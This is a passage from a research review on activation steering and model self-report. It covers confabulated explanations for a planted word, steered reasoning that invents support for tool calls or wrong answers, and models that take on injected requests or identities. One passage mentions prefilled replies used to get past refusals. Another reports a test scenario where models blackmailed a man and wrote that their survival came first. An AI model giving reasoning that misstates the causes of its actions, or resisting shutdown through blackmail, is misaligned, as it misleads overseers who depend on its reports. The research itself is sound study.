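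The model wrote that "bread" had come to mind immediately, "likely because this line is from a well-known short story". It gave the next line, in which the painting slants as though it would fall and a lady stands still to look at it. Then it wrote that this was "not quite right" and that it might have confused the story with another text. Finally, it called the association with bread "genuine but perhaps misplaced".

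Neither the story nor the second text, which the model offered as the source of the confusion, has any basis in the experiment. The sentence about the painting comes from a list of 50 unconnected lines about subjects such as seashells, tulip bulbs and hiking boots. Even if the story existed, it would not explain the answer, because the line the model quoted doesn't mention bread.

The claim that "bread" came to mind is different, because the activations on that sentence did contain a representation of bread and the model's answer depended on it. But the model mistook that representation for its own response to the painting, when Lindsey had put it there. Someone who finds a forged entry in their own diary may make the same kind of mistake, reading the entry correctly but drawing a false conclusion about what they did that day.

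"I meant to say it" therefore meets Lindsey's grounding condition, since a different internal state leads to a different answer, but it gives a false account of how the word got into the reply. The short story is entirely confabulated. The essay compares this with people, who may report accurately that they wanted something while making up the reason. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, did prefer the stockings they picked but were wrong about why.

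The withdrawal is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because the model could have noticed just by reading its own answer that a quotation that doesn't mention bread is a poor reason for saying "bread". Golden Gate Claude corrected its date for the Rwandan genocide in much the same way. However, the model gave up the story and kept the association. We would expect this if the stored activations still supported "bread" and nothing supported the story, but a single answer is not enough to establish that.

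### Checking a word against earlier predictions

Lindsey suggests that the model checks the word in the reply against what its earlier activations made likely, possibly using a kind of attention head that earlier Anthropic research called a concordance head. An attention head computes a vector called a query from the current token and a vector called a key from each earlier token, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. In a concordance head, the query would represent the word that was actually written and the key would represent the word the model was about to write.

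A toy version shows how such a check could produce all the results. Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, for art, food and weather. The painting sentence leaves a stored state of (3, 0, 0), and the word "bread" produces the query (0, 2, 0). A concept vector changes the stored state only if it is applied to the sentence.

| Vector added | Stored state | Match with "bread" | What Lindsey found |
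|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 0) | 0 | The model usually calls the word an accident |
| "Bread", on the sentence | (3, 4, 0) | 8 | Fewer apologies |
| "Lightning", on the sentence | (3, 0, 4) | 0 | More apologies than with "bread" |
| "Bread", on the later question | (3, 0, 0) | 0 | No similar fall in apologies |

The first number never changes, so the model can still copy out the sentence about the painting.

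Lindsey gives two reasons why training might have produced such a check. Knowing whether the last word was expected helps a model predict what comes next. Users also plant text in replies to get around a model's refusals, for instance by making it appear to have agreed already, and Anthropic trains Claude to resist this.

The mechanism remains a proposal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that Lindsey did not investigate what produces the effects in the study. Lindsey told VentureBeat that "some boring linear algebra mechanism" could account for each result in the paper. The toy check is a mechanism of this kind. It detects that "bread" fits the earlier state, but nothing in it represents an intention as an intention. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether models in the injected-thoughts test represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then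 report it. Here, the question is whether they represent their own states or merely react to a match and then report it.

It is also unclear what information the model uses to answer. The vector was applied to the sentence, so it may have made the sentence seem related to bread. The model could then have judged "bread" a reasonable answer without retrieving any earlier plan to say it. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy a sentence perfectly while associating it with the wrong things.

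Another experiment in Lindsey's paper complicates both readings. It used the same prompt and added the vectors to the same tokens, but let the models answer freely, and they often named the injected concept. Opus 4.1 might therefore have said "bread" without any prefill, which would make "I meant to say it" nearly true. But it named the concept most reliably when the vector was added two thirds of the way up the model, and adding the vector at that layer did not make it accept a planted word. The model therefore seems to check something earlier than the final choice of word. Adding the vector only at the position where the reply begins would test more directly whether a stored plan is involved.

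If Claude 3 Sonnet has a similar check, it would help to explain Golden Gate Claude. If the demo's clamp acted on every token, as in Anthropic's research paper, the check would have found that a remark about the bridge matched the activations before it, and the model would have had no internal sign that the remark was foreign. Such a model might well say it had "decided to be whimsical". This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why the model denied having mentioned the bridge at all.

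### When the planted text is more plausible

A model can easily disown an out-of-place word like "bread". In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested text that a model might plausibly have written. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then planted an argument for the opposite option and asked the model whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else.

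Claude Opus 4.5 recognised planted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared in the conversation, and never disowned text it had written itself. The recognition rate rose to 95% for planted reasoning under the strongest prompting. When asked the ordinary question, the model accepted most of the planted text as its own, without any change to its activations.

Wang and colleagues also found that a mismatch in writing style mainly affected whether a model said the text was not its own, and a mismatch with its preferences mainly affected whether it went back to its usual choice. In 28% of trials with a fabricated earlier answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference but still claimed the planted answer as its own. On longer coding transcripts, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own. In one setup, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting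 tags left by the testing software as a reason for deciding that text was not its own.

These cues are all visible in the text, so a model can correctly disown a reply without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey's vector experiments show that stored activations can affect the answer when the planted text is one absurd word. It is still unclear how much these activations contribute in an ordinary conversation, where style and content also give clues.

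### Where the reason comes from

Lindsey's numbers measure whether the model claims it intended the word, not the reason it gives. The experiment cut each answer off after 20 tokens, which is long enough to show whether the model apologises but too short to include the story about the painting or the model's withdrawal of that story. The two full examples show that Opus 4.1 can invent a reason, but not how often it does so or how often it then backs down.

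The model also had no reason of its own for the word, since the painting had not made it think of bread. The only accurate answers were that it didn't know or that something outside it was responsible. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model would report a real reason if it had one. To test that, researchers would have to let the model choose its own word, ask why, and trace the cause of the choice independently.

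Lindsey also did not test whether the short story drew on the planted state. The model may have accepted "bread" because of its activations and then written the story from the visible text, looking for anything that could connect a crooked painting with bread. It would help to give an unsteered model the same conversation, tell it that it had meant the word, and see whether it makes up the same kinds of story. The Golden Gate Claude chats also lacked a comparison with an unsteered model.

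## Do reasoning models invent arguments for decisions they were steered into?

The model explained the planted word only because the user asked it to. Reasoning models explain themselves without being asked, because their developers trained them to write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a steering vector has biased the decision, the reasoning must either resist that bias or find a way to reach the decision the vector pushes toward. Three studies from 2026 examined what models write in this situation.

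### Steering a decision before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between calling a tool, such as a weather look-up, and replying in words. They tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Both include requests that none of the available tools can meet.

The researchers first recorded each model's activations just before it wrote any reasoning, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them whether the model would end up calling a tool. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. This doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because the prompt shows whether a suitable tool exists and the probe may be detecting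 that.

Steering tests whether the signal affects what the model does. Esakkiraja and colleagues built a vector from the difference between cases that ended in a tool call and cases that did not. They added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, using a positive strength to push towards a call and a negative strength to push away from one. For each direction, they picked 100 cases in which the unsteered model had made the opposite choice.

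At the highest strength, steering towards a tool call changed Qwen3-4B's decision in 62 of 100 cases on When2Call and 53 on BFCL, and GLM-Z1-9B's in 21 and 79. Steering away from a call changed 49 and 26 of Qwen3-4B's decisions, and 11 and 58 of GLM-Z1-9B's. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none, so the changes depended on the steering vector's direction, not just its size.

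### "Play baby Shark"

In one case, the user typed "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was set_volume. The probe estimated the chance of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the tool could change the volume but not play a song, and told the user so.

With the vector at strength 12, the reasoning began with the same observations. The model noted the request, found set_volume and wrote that the user wanted music, not a change of volume. Then it wrote "Wait", restated the request and the tool's name, and concluded, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100." It called the tool with that value.

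The two arguments rest on the same facts up to the "Wait", and those facts still count against the call. The steered version adds no reason why a volume control would start a song, only another mention of the two together before a "so". The model also invented the figure of 100, since the user had said nothing about loudness. Someone reading only the reasoning would conclude that the model had misunderstood the tool's purpose, although it had described the tool correctly a few lines earlier.

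Arguments against making a tool call can be harder to fault. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched for one at once. The steered model's reasoning was nearly three times as long. It cited the tool's example, "New York, NY", and raised the possibility that the search needed a state. The model then asked the user for more details. A cautious assistant might have raised the same doubt without steering.

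### Inventing support and dismissing obstacles

Two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered reply with the unsteered one and chose one of six labels for the change. One label, "no meaningful difference", never applied to a changed decision. The table totals the changed decisions on which the judges agreed, across both steered models and both benchmarks.

| What the steered reasoning did | Pushed into a call (161) | Pushed out of a call (88) |
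|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, values or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Admitted an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Argued fluently with no sign of conflict | 1 | 23 |
| Hedged and re-evaluated at length | 0 | 29 |
| Changed direction partway | 4 | 32 |

Invented support and dismissed obstacles account for 156 of the 161 decisions to call a tool. On BFCL the judges often disagreed about which of the two labels fitted, so the combined count is more reliable than the count for either label. The judges also knew which reply came from the steered model and which way the vector pushed, which may have made them more likely to find fault with that reply.

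The difference between the columns probably comes as much from the nature of tool calls as from steering. The unsteered model had declined these calls, often because a tool or a piece of information was missing, so making one means supplying what is missing or ignoring the gap. Declining a call requires only a doubt, so a model steered towards refusal has little need to make anything up and can hesitate until it declines.

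### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined where such an argument goes wrong. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason, and which reasoned step by step because the prompt told them to. Each question had two possible answers and asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from some clues, an action is socially acceptable, or a sentence about sport is plausible.

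The researchers built a vector from the activations at the last token before the reasoning and added it at every token the model then wrote. They used it to steer the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. As a control, they steered with random directions of the same length. These also changed many answers, with the share levelling off near 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. The vector changed more answers than the random directions in every pairing of model and task.

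An argument for a wrong answer must contain a fault. GPT-5-mini judged whether any premise was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" only when a false premise does support the answer, and "hallucination" when both faults are present. Their "confabulation" is therefore narrower than this report's. To check the judge, they had it label 200 of the replies twice.

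| Fault in the argument | Example | First judging | Second judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise, conclusion follows | Told that Mel finished above Ada, the model writes that Ada finished above Mel, so Ada came first | 47 | 41 |
| True premises, conclusion does not follow | Limes are the cheapest, so "limes is the cheapest" is implausible | 40 | 35 |
| Both | The model misstates what two clues about birds on a branch show, then draws a conclusion they would not support | 108 | 122 |
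| Neither | Impossible for a wrong answer, so the judge must have erred | 5 | 2 |

The judge gave the same label both times in 81.5% of cases. More than half of the arguments had both faults, and that share generally grew with steering strength. One of them contained the non-word "choyevness". Much of what looks like rationalisation in this sample is therefore incoherent reasoning, which strong steering tends to produce. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, an earlier pilot, tested one model on the sports questions and left out the strengths that made replies incoherent. Of its 69 arguments, 31 had a false premise that supported the answer and 34 had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow.

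The steered model's false premises can be oddly well suited to the wrong answer. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, for example, it wrote that he was a basketball player. According to the pilot, the model plans its argument to suit the answer, rather than reasoning honestly from beliefs that the vector has damaged. Its argument is that making an implausible sentence plausible takes premises that fit together, and random damage would seldom produce such premises, which involved a different sport each time.

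A simpler possibility is that the vector influences each sentence as the model writes it, without the model planning an argument. In the pilot, one steered model wrote that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player, which is true, and then that a bicycle kick is common in basketball, which is false. By the second sentence, "basketball" was already in the text and the vector was still pushing towards "plausible", which may have made the model more likely to say that the player and the move fit together. Cox and colleagues' later analysis also suggests this explanation. When they translated their vectors back into vocabulary, they found general words such as "impossible" and "incompatible", not labels for an answer.

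### A request the user never made

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered what the model took its instructions to be, rather than its decision. The tasks were haikus on unusual subjects. Suppose the user asks for a haiku about a cellphone and the researcher wants one about a quark. Ou first ran the model on "Write a haiku about a quark" and recorded its activations over the last few tokens before it began to reply, across a band of layers. Ou then removed the part that such prompts share and added the rest at the same positions while the model read the cellphone request. Ou added no vector while the model wrote, though later tokens could still draw on the altered activations.

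All six models (7 to 32 billion parameters) adopted the wrong subject. When Ou forced them to quote their request word for word, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. The four models that reliably finished a haiku wrote 95 of their 96 haikus about the injected topic. The reasoning opened with the injected quark and did not mention the requested cellphone.

An ordinary concept vector did not have this effect. When Ou added one during generation at various layers and strengths, the model either stayed on the subject of the cellphone or repeated itself. Golden Gate Claude's clamp therefore probably would not have rewritten its users' questions in this way. Ou's recording probably had the effect because it came from a model about to carry out a request, so it contained the request as well as the subject.

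### How far warnings helped

Ou then added warnings to the prompt. The vaguest said only that something was off. A second told the model to reread the request and check its subject, and the most explicit named the true topic. The table gives the share of haikus on each subject, with 96 haikus per row.

| Warning | Injected topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
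| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| "Something is off" | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| The true topic by name | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

Naming the right answer helped no more than the vague hint. Repeated runs of the same case were almost identical, so the 96 haikus amount to about 32 independent cases. That is too few to rank the warnings but enough to show that full recovery was rare, with an upper limit of about 8% under any warning. In a smaller test, telling the models that somebody had modified them did not bring back the true topic either.

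Two controls rule out simple explanations. In the first, Ou confined the injection to a neutral instruction at the end of the prompt, leaving the request and the warning untouched, and one model still misquoted its request in seven of eight cases. In the second, Ou replaced the injection with an ordinary typed request for the wrong topic and kept the warning that named the other topic. The model then followed the warning in six of eight cases, although the same warning had failed to overturn the injected request.

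The warnings did change the reasoning. One model, asked about a quark and steered towards antibiotics, wrote that the user had first asked for a quark but then "corrected themselves and said antibiotics". The user had never mentioned antibiotics. Ou coded 72 pieces of reasoning that this model produced after a warning, 24 for each of the three warnings. Such stories about the user appeared in 2 of the 24 after the vague hint, 8 after the instruction to reread and 11 after the explicit warning. The rest asserted the injected topic. These numbers are small, and misreading is hard to distinguish from inventing. A human coder and the judge model agreed on 21 of 24 cases, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

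The stories are more plausible than they first appear. Ou placed the warning inside the user's message, where "Wait, something is off" looks like a user's second thought. A model whose activations represent a request for a quark could reasonably infer a correction when it reads a sentence about a cellphone. But a helpful assistant would then write about the cellphone. In one case the model reasoned that the user "probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake" and wrote its poem about mitochondria anyway. The story explains the clash between the two topics but not the choice of mitochondria, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, as with the argument about the limes.

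Ou suggests that these stories treat the user's supposed mistake charitably because the models were trained to be polite assistants, but the study does not test this. A more pointed challenge did work in a related test, in which Ou injected an instruction such as "write in French only". A later message naming the true request restored the output, although the models' reasoning still treated it as the user changing their mind.

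### Why the model does not notice

In Lindsey's concept-injection tests, Claude models sometimes reported a foreign thought. Ou attributes the difference to what each intervention leaves intact. Concept injection adds a concept but doesn't alter the model's sense of what the user wanted, so the model can compare the two. Ou's edit overwrites that sense, so the model has no accurate version to check it against, and the genuine material can look out of place instead.

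This explanation fits the stories well, since the warned models registered a clash and resolved it in favour of the altered side. It would also explain why checking made no difference. When Ou injected a prompt to recheck the instruction through the same internal channel, the model recovered the true topic in none of 24 attempts, because it was checking against the version that the edit had changed.

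The true request was still in the prompt, and Ou found that the model attended to it two to three times as strongly as in an unaltered run, so "no clean reference" is too strong if it means that the request had vanished. Blocking that attention made no difference to the injected haikus, although the same block in an unaltered run made the model lose its topic every time. The true request therefore reached the model, but the injected one overrode it. The haikus about both topics look like cases where the injected request overrode it only partly. Ou's account would be more exact if it said that the model had no reference it relied on more than the altered one.

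Nobody has yet tested the explanation by applying both kinds of intervention to one model. Lindsey's reports came mostly from large Claude models, while Ou tested much smaller open models, which may explain part of the difference. Ou also scored haikus, reasoning and quoted requests rather than asking a model whether anything had altered its processing.

In this setting, an outsider who reads the prompt can see that a poem about a quark does not answer a request about a cellphone, while the model misquotes the request it has just read. The cause is harder to find from outside. When Ou gave three frontier models the transcripts without revealing the injection, they first attributed the errors to ordinary faults such as shuffled training data. After Ou rearranged the topics at random, they concluded that the defect was deliberate, but only one considered steering a strong candidate.

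### Does the argument help to carry out the decision?

A model's written argument can misstate why it acted and still help cause the action. The "baby Shark" reasoning never mentions the vector, so it is a false account of the cause. But once the model has written that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, that sentence becomes part of its input and makes the call more likely.

Qwen3-4B can run with its reasoning switched off, which allows a rough test of whether the reasoning affects the decision. At the highest steering strength, Esakkiraja and colleagues could push it into a tool call in 62 of 100 When2Call cases with reasoning on and 29 with it off. On BFCL the figures were 53 and 27. The gap suggests that the reasoning helps produce the decision and doesn't only justify one already made. The comparison isn't clean, however, because a model that reasons first receives the steering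 vector over hundreds of extra tokens before it decides. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, saw a similar pattern when they steered models towards emotions such as fear and gave them gambles to accept or refuse. On many tasks, steering had little effect on the models' choices unless they reasoned first.

Cox and colleagues have evidence on the other side. When they replaced the reasoning of unsteered models with three dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. In the arguments with true premises and a wrong conclusion, the vector evidently changed the answer without acting through the premises. But they acknowledge that the vector may have acted directly on the choice between "yes" and "no", because they kept adding it while the model wrote its final answer. The one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS 20B, hardly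 responded to the steering, and they suspect its answers depend more on the reasoning it writes.

In Ou's experiment, no steering vector is active while the model writes, but Ou never removed or replaced the reasoning to see whether the haiku would change. Ou calls the reasoning an amplifier that builds a small seed into hundreds of words. This is plausible for the unwarned runs, in which the reasoning and poem agree, but less plausible for runs in which the model identifies the right topic and then ignores it.

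How much a model's reasoning contributes to its answer also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from the activations of two large reasoning models long before the text revealed it, especially on simple recall questions. On hard science questions, the reasoning contributed more to the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models partway through arithmetic word problems, asked for the answer at once, and concluded that they were working it out as they wrote. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe applied before the reasoning began identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, against 18.0% by chance. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* steered models' stored judgements of which option was correct. The models then confabulated support for the option they were pushed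 to, though reasoning to a ready-made answer was less common in step-by-step mathematics. When a model can reach an answer at once, its reasoning can become a justification for that answer, but when it has to work the answer out, a steering vector has to influence or disrupt the steps.

The most direct test used hints in the prompt rather than steering. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked cases where the model chose that answer without mentioning the professor, then copied the opening sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the note and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The copied reasoning could therefore bias the answer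 even without the note.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes this as a slight push on many small choices, and suggests that a hint might raise the chance of a supporting sentence from 5% to 10%. If a piece of reasoning has 20 places where such a sentence could appear, and three are enough to settle the answer, the chance of getting at least three is about 8% without the hint and 32% with it, and no single sentence would look suspicious. A weak vector acting on every token could work in the same way, but none of the three steering studies tested this by moving steered reasoning into an unsteered run.

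Macar and colleagues also found sentences in the reasoning that had almost no effect on what the models did. In a test scenario where models threatened to expose a man's affair, some wrote that their own survival came before other ethical considerations. The rate of blackmail hardly changed when the researchers repeatedly regenerated the reasoning until that idea no longer appeared, although a reader looking for the motive would have picked it. Sentences that laid out the plan had a larger effect.

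## When does steering change who the model says it is?

Steering can change who a model says it is as well as what it talks about. Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge when its feature for the bridge was clamped, and other steered models have given themselves human names, birthplaces and careers. This probably happens because of how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in text by many kinds of writers, so it has to infer who is speaking and continue in that voice. Post-training then teaches it to speak as one character, the helpful AI assistant. Anthropic compares talking to a language model to talking to a character. On this view, the model's answer to "Who are you?" depends on which speaker its activations favour at that moment, and either a prompt or a steering vector can change that.

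### Prior odds, evidence and a sudden flip

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) put prompts and steering into one formula. They start from Bayes' rule, which updates the odds of a hypothesis as evidence arrives. Let c be a persona, c′ everything other than c, and x the text so far. In logarithms, the rule is a sum:

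log o(c | x) = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term is the prior, which is how strongly the model favours the persona before it reads anything. The second measures how much better the persona explains the text than the alternatives do. Examples of the persona's answers in the prompt raise the second term, with diminishing returns. A steering vector along the persona's direction adds the same amount whatever the text, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior. Together these give

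log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, a is the effect of each unit of steering, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. N is the number of examples, γ sets their weight, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. The probability that the model answers as the persona would is 1 / (1 + e^(−log o)).

The tests mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 example exchanges in the prompt. The model answered questions about whether it would make a given statement, and the personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting.

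These numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose c is "the speaker is the Eiffel Tower", with b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Then N lines in the tower's voice add the square root of N.

| Steering strength | Log odds, no lines | Chance of the tower's voice, no lines | Chance after 4 lines | Lines needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 2% | 36 |
| 1 | −4 | 2% | 12% | 16 |
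| 2 | −2 | 12% | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 88% | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 98% | 0 |

Every unit of steering adds 2 to the log odds. The first unit raises the chance from 0.2% to 2%, which a user would hardly notice, but the third raises it from 12% to 50%. Similarly, four lines of text do almost nothing without steering but raise the chance to 50% at strength 2. If the model's own words count as evidence in the same way, one remark in the tower's voice at strength 2 would raise the chance of another from 12% to 27%. The model could then adopt a new identity partway through a conversation even though the vector stays constant.

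Bigelow and colleagues measured only "yes" and "no" answers, so applying the formula to "Who are you?", where the answer is a name, goes beyond their data. The formula also fails at very high steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. The constant added to the log odds could represent a prior, but it could equally represent one extra piece of evidence that is the same in every conversation. The formula fits equally well either way.

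### Steering away from the Assistant

A bridge or tower vector gives the model a new identity, whereas in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a vector that only removes the old one. They prompted three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five versions of every role prompt. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had adopted it to get a vector. The roles differed most along one line, with bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The models' ordinary assistant character was almost at the consultants' end.

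The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average activation across the roles it fully played. Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant along this axis, at a middle layer and at every token. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because unsteered models usually accept these roles but still call themselves AI. They tested each role with four system prompts and five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", for 1,000 combinations. Another language model labelled each answer as coming from an AI assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical one.

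All three models took on a new identity in more of their answers when the researchers steered them away from the Assistant. Llama changed identity most readily, and it took on human and nonhuman characters equally often. Qwen was the most likely to take on a human identity, while Gemma seldom did and more often took on nonhuman characters. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical prose.

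| Model and assigned role | Question | Without steering | Steered away from the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, debugger | Its name | Qwen | Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience |
| Qwen, economist | Where it came from | Developed in China by Tongyi Lab | Born in São Paulo |
| Llama, engineer | Whether it is a large language model | Yes, and also an engineer | "No, I am not a large language model" |
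| Llama, planner | Its name | Ethan Thompson | Ka'zion |

Neither the prompt nor the vector specified São Paulo as a birthplace. The prompt asked for an economist, the vector weakened the assistant character, and the model filled in a birthplace because a person would have one. Bortolotti's patient Henry confabulated in much the same way. Llama's planner invented a name without steering, so a role prompt alone can be enough to produce one. Since every trial included a role prompt, the experiment shows that steering makes models commit more fully to an assigned identity, but not that Qwen would call itself Alex Carter if the prompt hadn't mentioned debugging.

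Conversation alone can move a model along the same axis. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in long conversations with the three unsteered models. Coding and writing tasks kept the unsteered models near the Assistant end, but emotional disclosures and discussions of AI self-awareness moved them away. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. This complicates interviews with steered models, because questions about a model's inner workings are the kind that shift an unsteered one.

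The researchers could also keep a model in character by raising its position on the axis whenever it fell below a set minimum. In one conversation, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first but later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers enforced the minimum, Qwen kept hedging.

These models were mid-sized and none used reasoning, and the results may not carry over to other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares a similar assistant direction across languages. Cosine similarity to the English direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.92 in languages with plentiful training text and 0.71 in those with little, so a vector computed in English may work less well in languages with little training text.

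### What an Eiffel Tower model says it is

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) recreated the Golden Gate Claude demo by steering an Eiffel Tower feature in a Llama model. At a steering strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8, except perhaps a leaning towards French food and culture, and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

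The vector changed who this model said it was at a lower strength than it changed the topic. The reverse happened in riceissa's chat with Golden Gate Claude, which called itself Claude but kept bringing up the bridge. The formula allows for both results because b can differ between questions and between models. Anthropic may have trained the answer "I am Claude" more firmly than Meta trained Llama's, but two prompts and one saved chat are too little evidence to tell.

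The small model was also much harder to steer. The feature's highest natural value was 4.77, so Anthropic's tenfold setting would mean a strength of about 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. In an early test on 400 prompts, fluency at the best setting averaged 0.78 out of 2, compared with 1.55 for an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower. Louapre scored whether answers referred to the tower, not what the model claimed to be, so the results don't show how often it claimed to be the tower. *Model Steering*, a teaching notebook, also describes the model speaking as a "large metal structure", but it lists the Eiffel Tower article among its readings and is not an independent replication.

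### A false belief or a character?

A Llama model that says it is made of metal may have a false belief about itself, may be playing a character while still representing itself as a language model, or may simply have completed "I am" with a word the steering vector made more likely. The formula cannot distinguish these cases, because Bigelow and colleagues infer what they call belief from how often the model answers as the persona would.

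Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested the difference without steering in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and wrote false statements that each figure would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They used a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements to measure whether the model's activations represented a claim as true. In a second test, they put the claim in the model's reply and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a third, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

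They compared brief training on in-character answers, deeper character training, and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. The truth score runs from 0 for a typical falsehood to 1 for a typical truth. The last row uses different false claims, and its truth score comes from claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

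| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief character training | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

With only a system prompt, the model answered every question about its name, era and birthplace as if it were the figure, while its representation of the facts hardly changed. A confident "I am Darwin" is therefore poor evidence that the model holds a false belief. However, the statements used to test its representation of the facts were about the world, not the model itself.

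The challenge test has a flaw when used on a steered model. If the vector stays on, the model may stick to its claim only because of the steering. If the researcher turns the vector off and the claim disappears, the model may still have believed it, since removing the vector could also remove a false belief. Asking the model directly doesn't help either. Unsteered Llama admitted that it was role-playing an economist, while steered Llama would not say so plainly. But a model playing an economist would also deny playing a part, so the denial is consistent with both role-play and false belief.

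Reasoning that depends on the identity is more informative. A model that represented itself as a tower should have trouble explaining how it can translate a paragraph or read a pasted document. Golden Gate Claude kept writing recipes and refusing to help steal cars, as an assistant would. This fits the character reading better, although a model could keep its trained habits however it represented itself.

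The probe test would check whether "I am a language model" still registers as true while the model claims to be a tower. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight existing probes separate truth from falsehood, with a score of 0.5 equal to guessing. It used 8,916 answers from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half as characters such as a flat-earther. One probe scored 0.90 on the answers as the models gave them, but 0.33 when both true and false answers appeared under the same character prompt, which means it usually ranked the falsehood as truer. Some probes had learned to detect likely or obedient answers. Steering makes "I am a tower" more likely, so such a probe could score it as true even if the model doesn't believe it. A new probe, trained on cases where the instructions demanded the false answer, scored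 0.98. It would be a better choice if steering with vectors for unrelated concepts didn't change its readings.

Features could also help show whether a steered model is playing a character. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma 3 4B as itself, as four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as a writer of stories. A feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona, but in at most about 2% of stories. The personas therefore kept something of the assistant. If the feature also stayed active while a steered model claimed to be a tower, that would support the view that the model was playing a character. If the feature were inactive, that would be weaker evidence that the model believed its claim, because the feature is also rarely active when the model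 writes stories, and a model can write a character's lines without believing them.

Danilov and colleagues also found two features that are usually active when the model plays a role and rarely active when it speaks as the Assistant. When they suppressed these features, the model went back to sounding like the Assistant, and often seemed to describe the role rather than play it. A researcher could suppress the same two features while leaving the tower vector on. If the model then called itself a language model but still brought up the tower, its earlier claim to be the tower was probably part of a role.

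## When does a steered model notice its drift, and can it stop?

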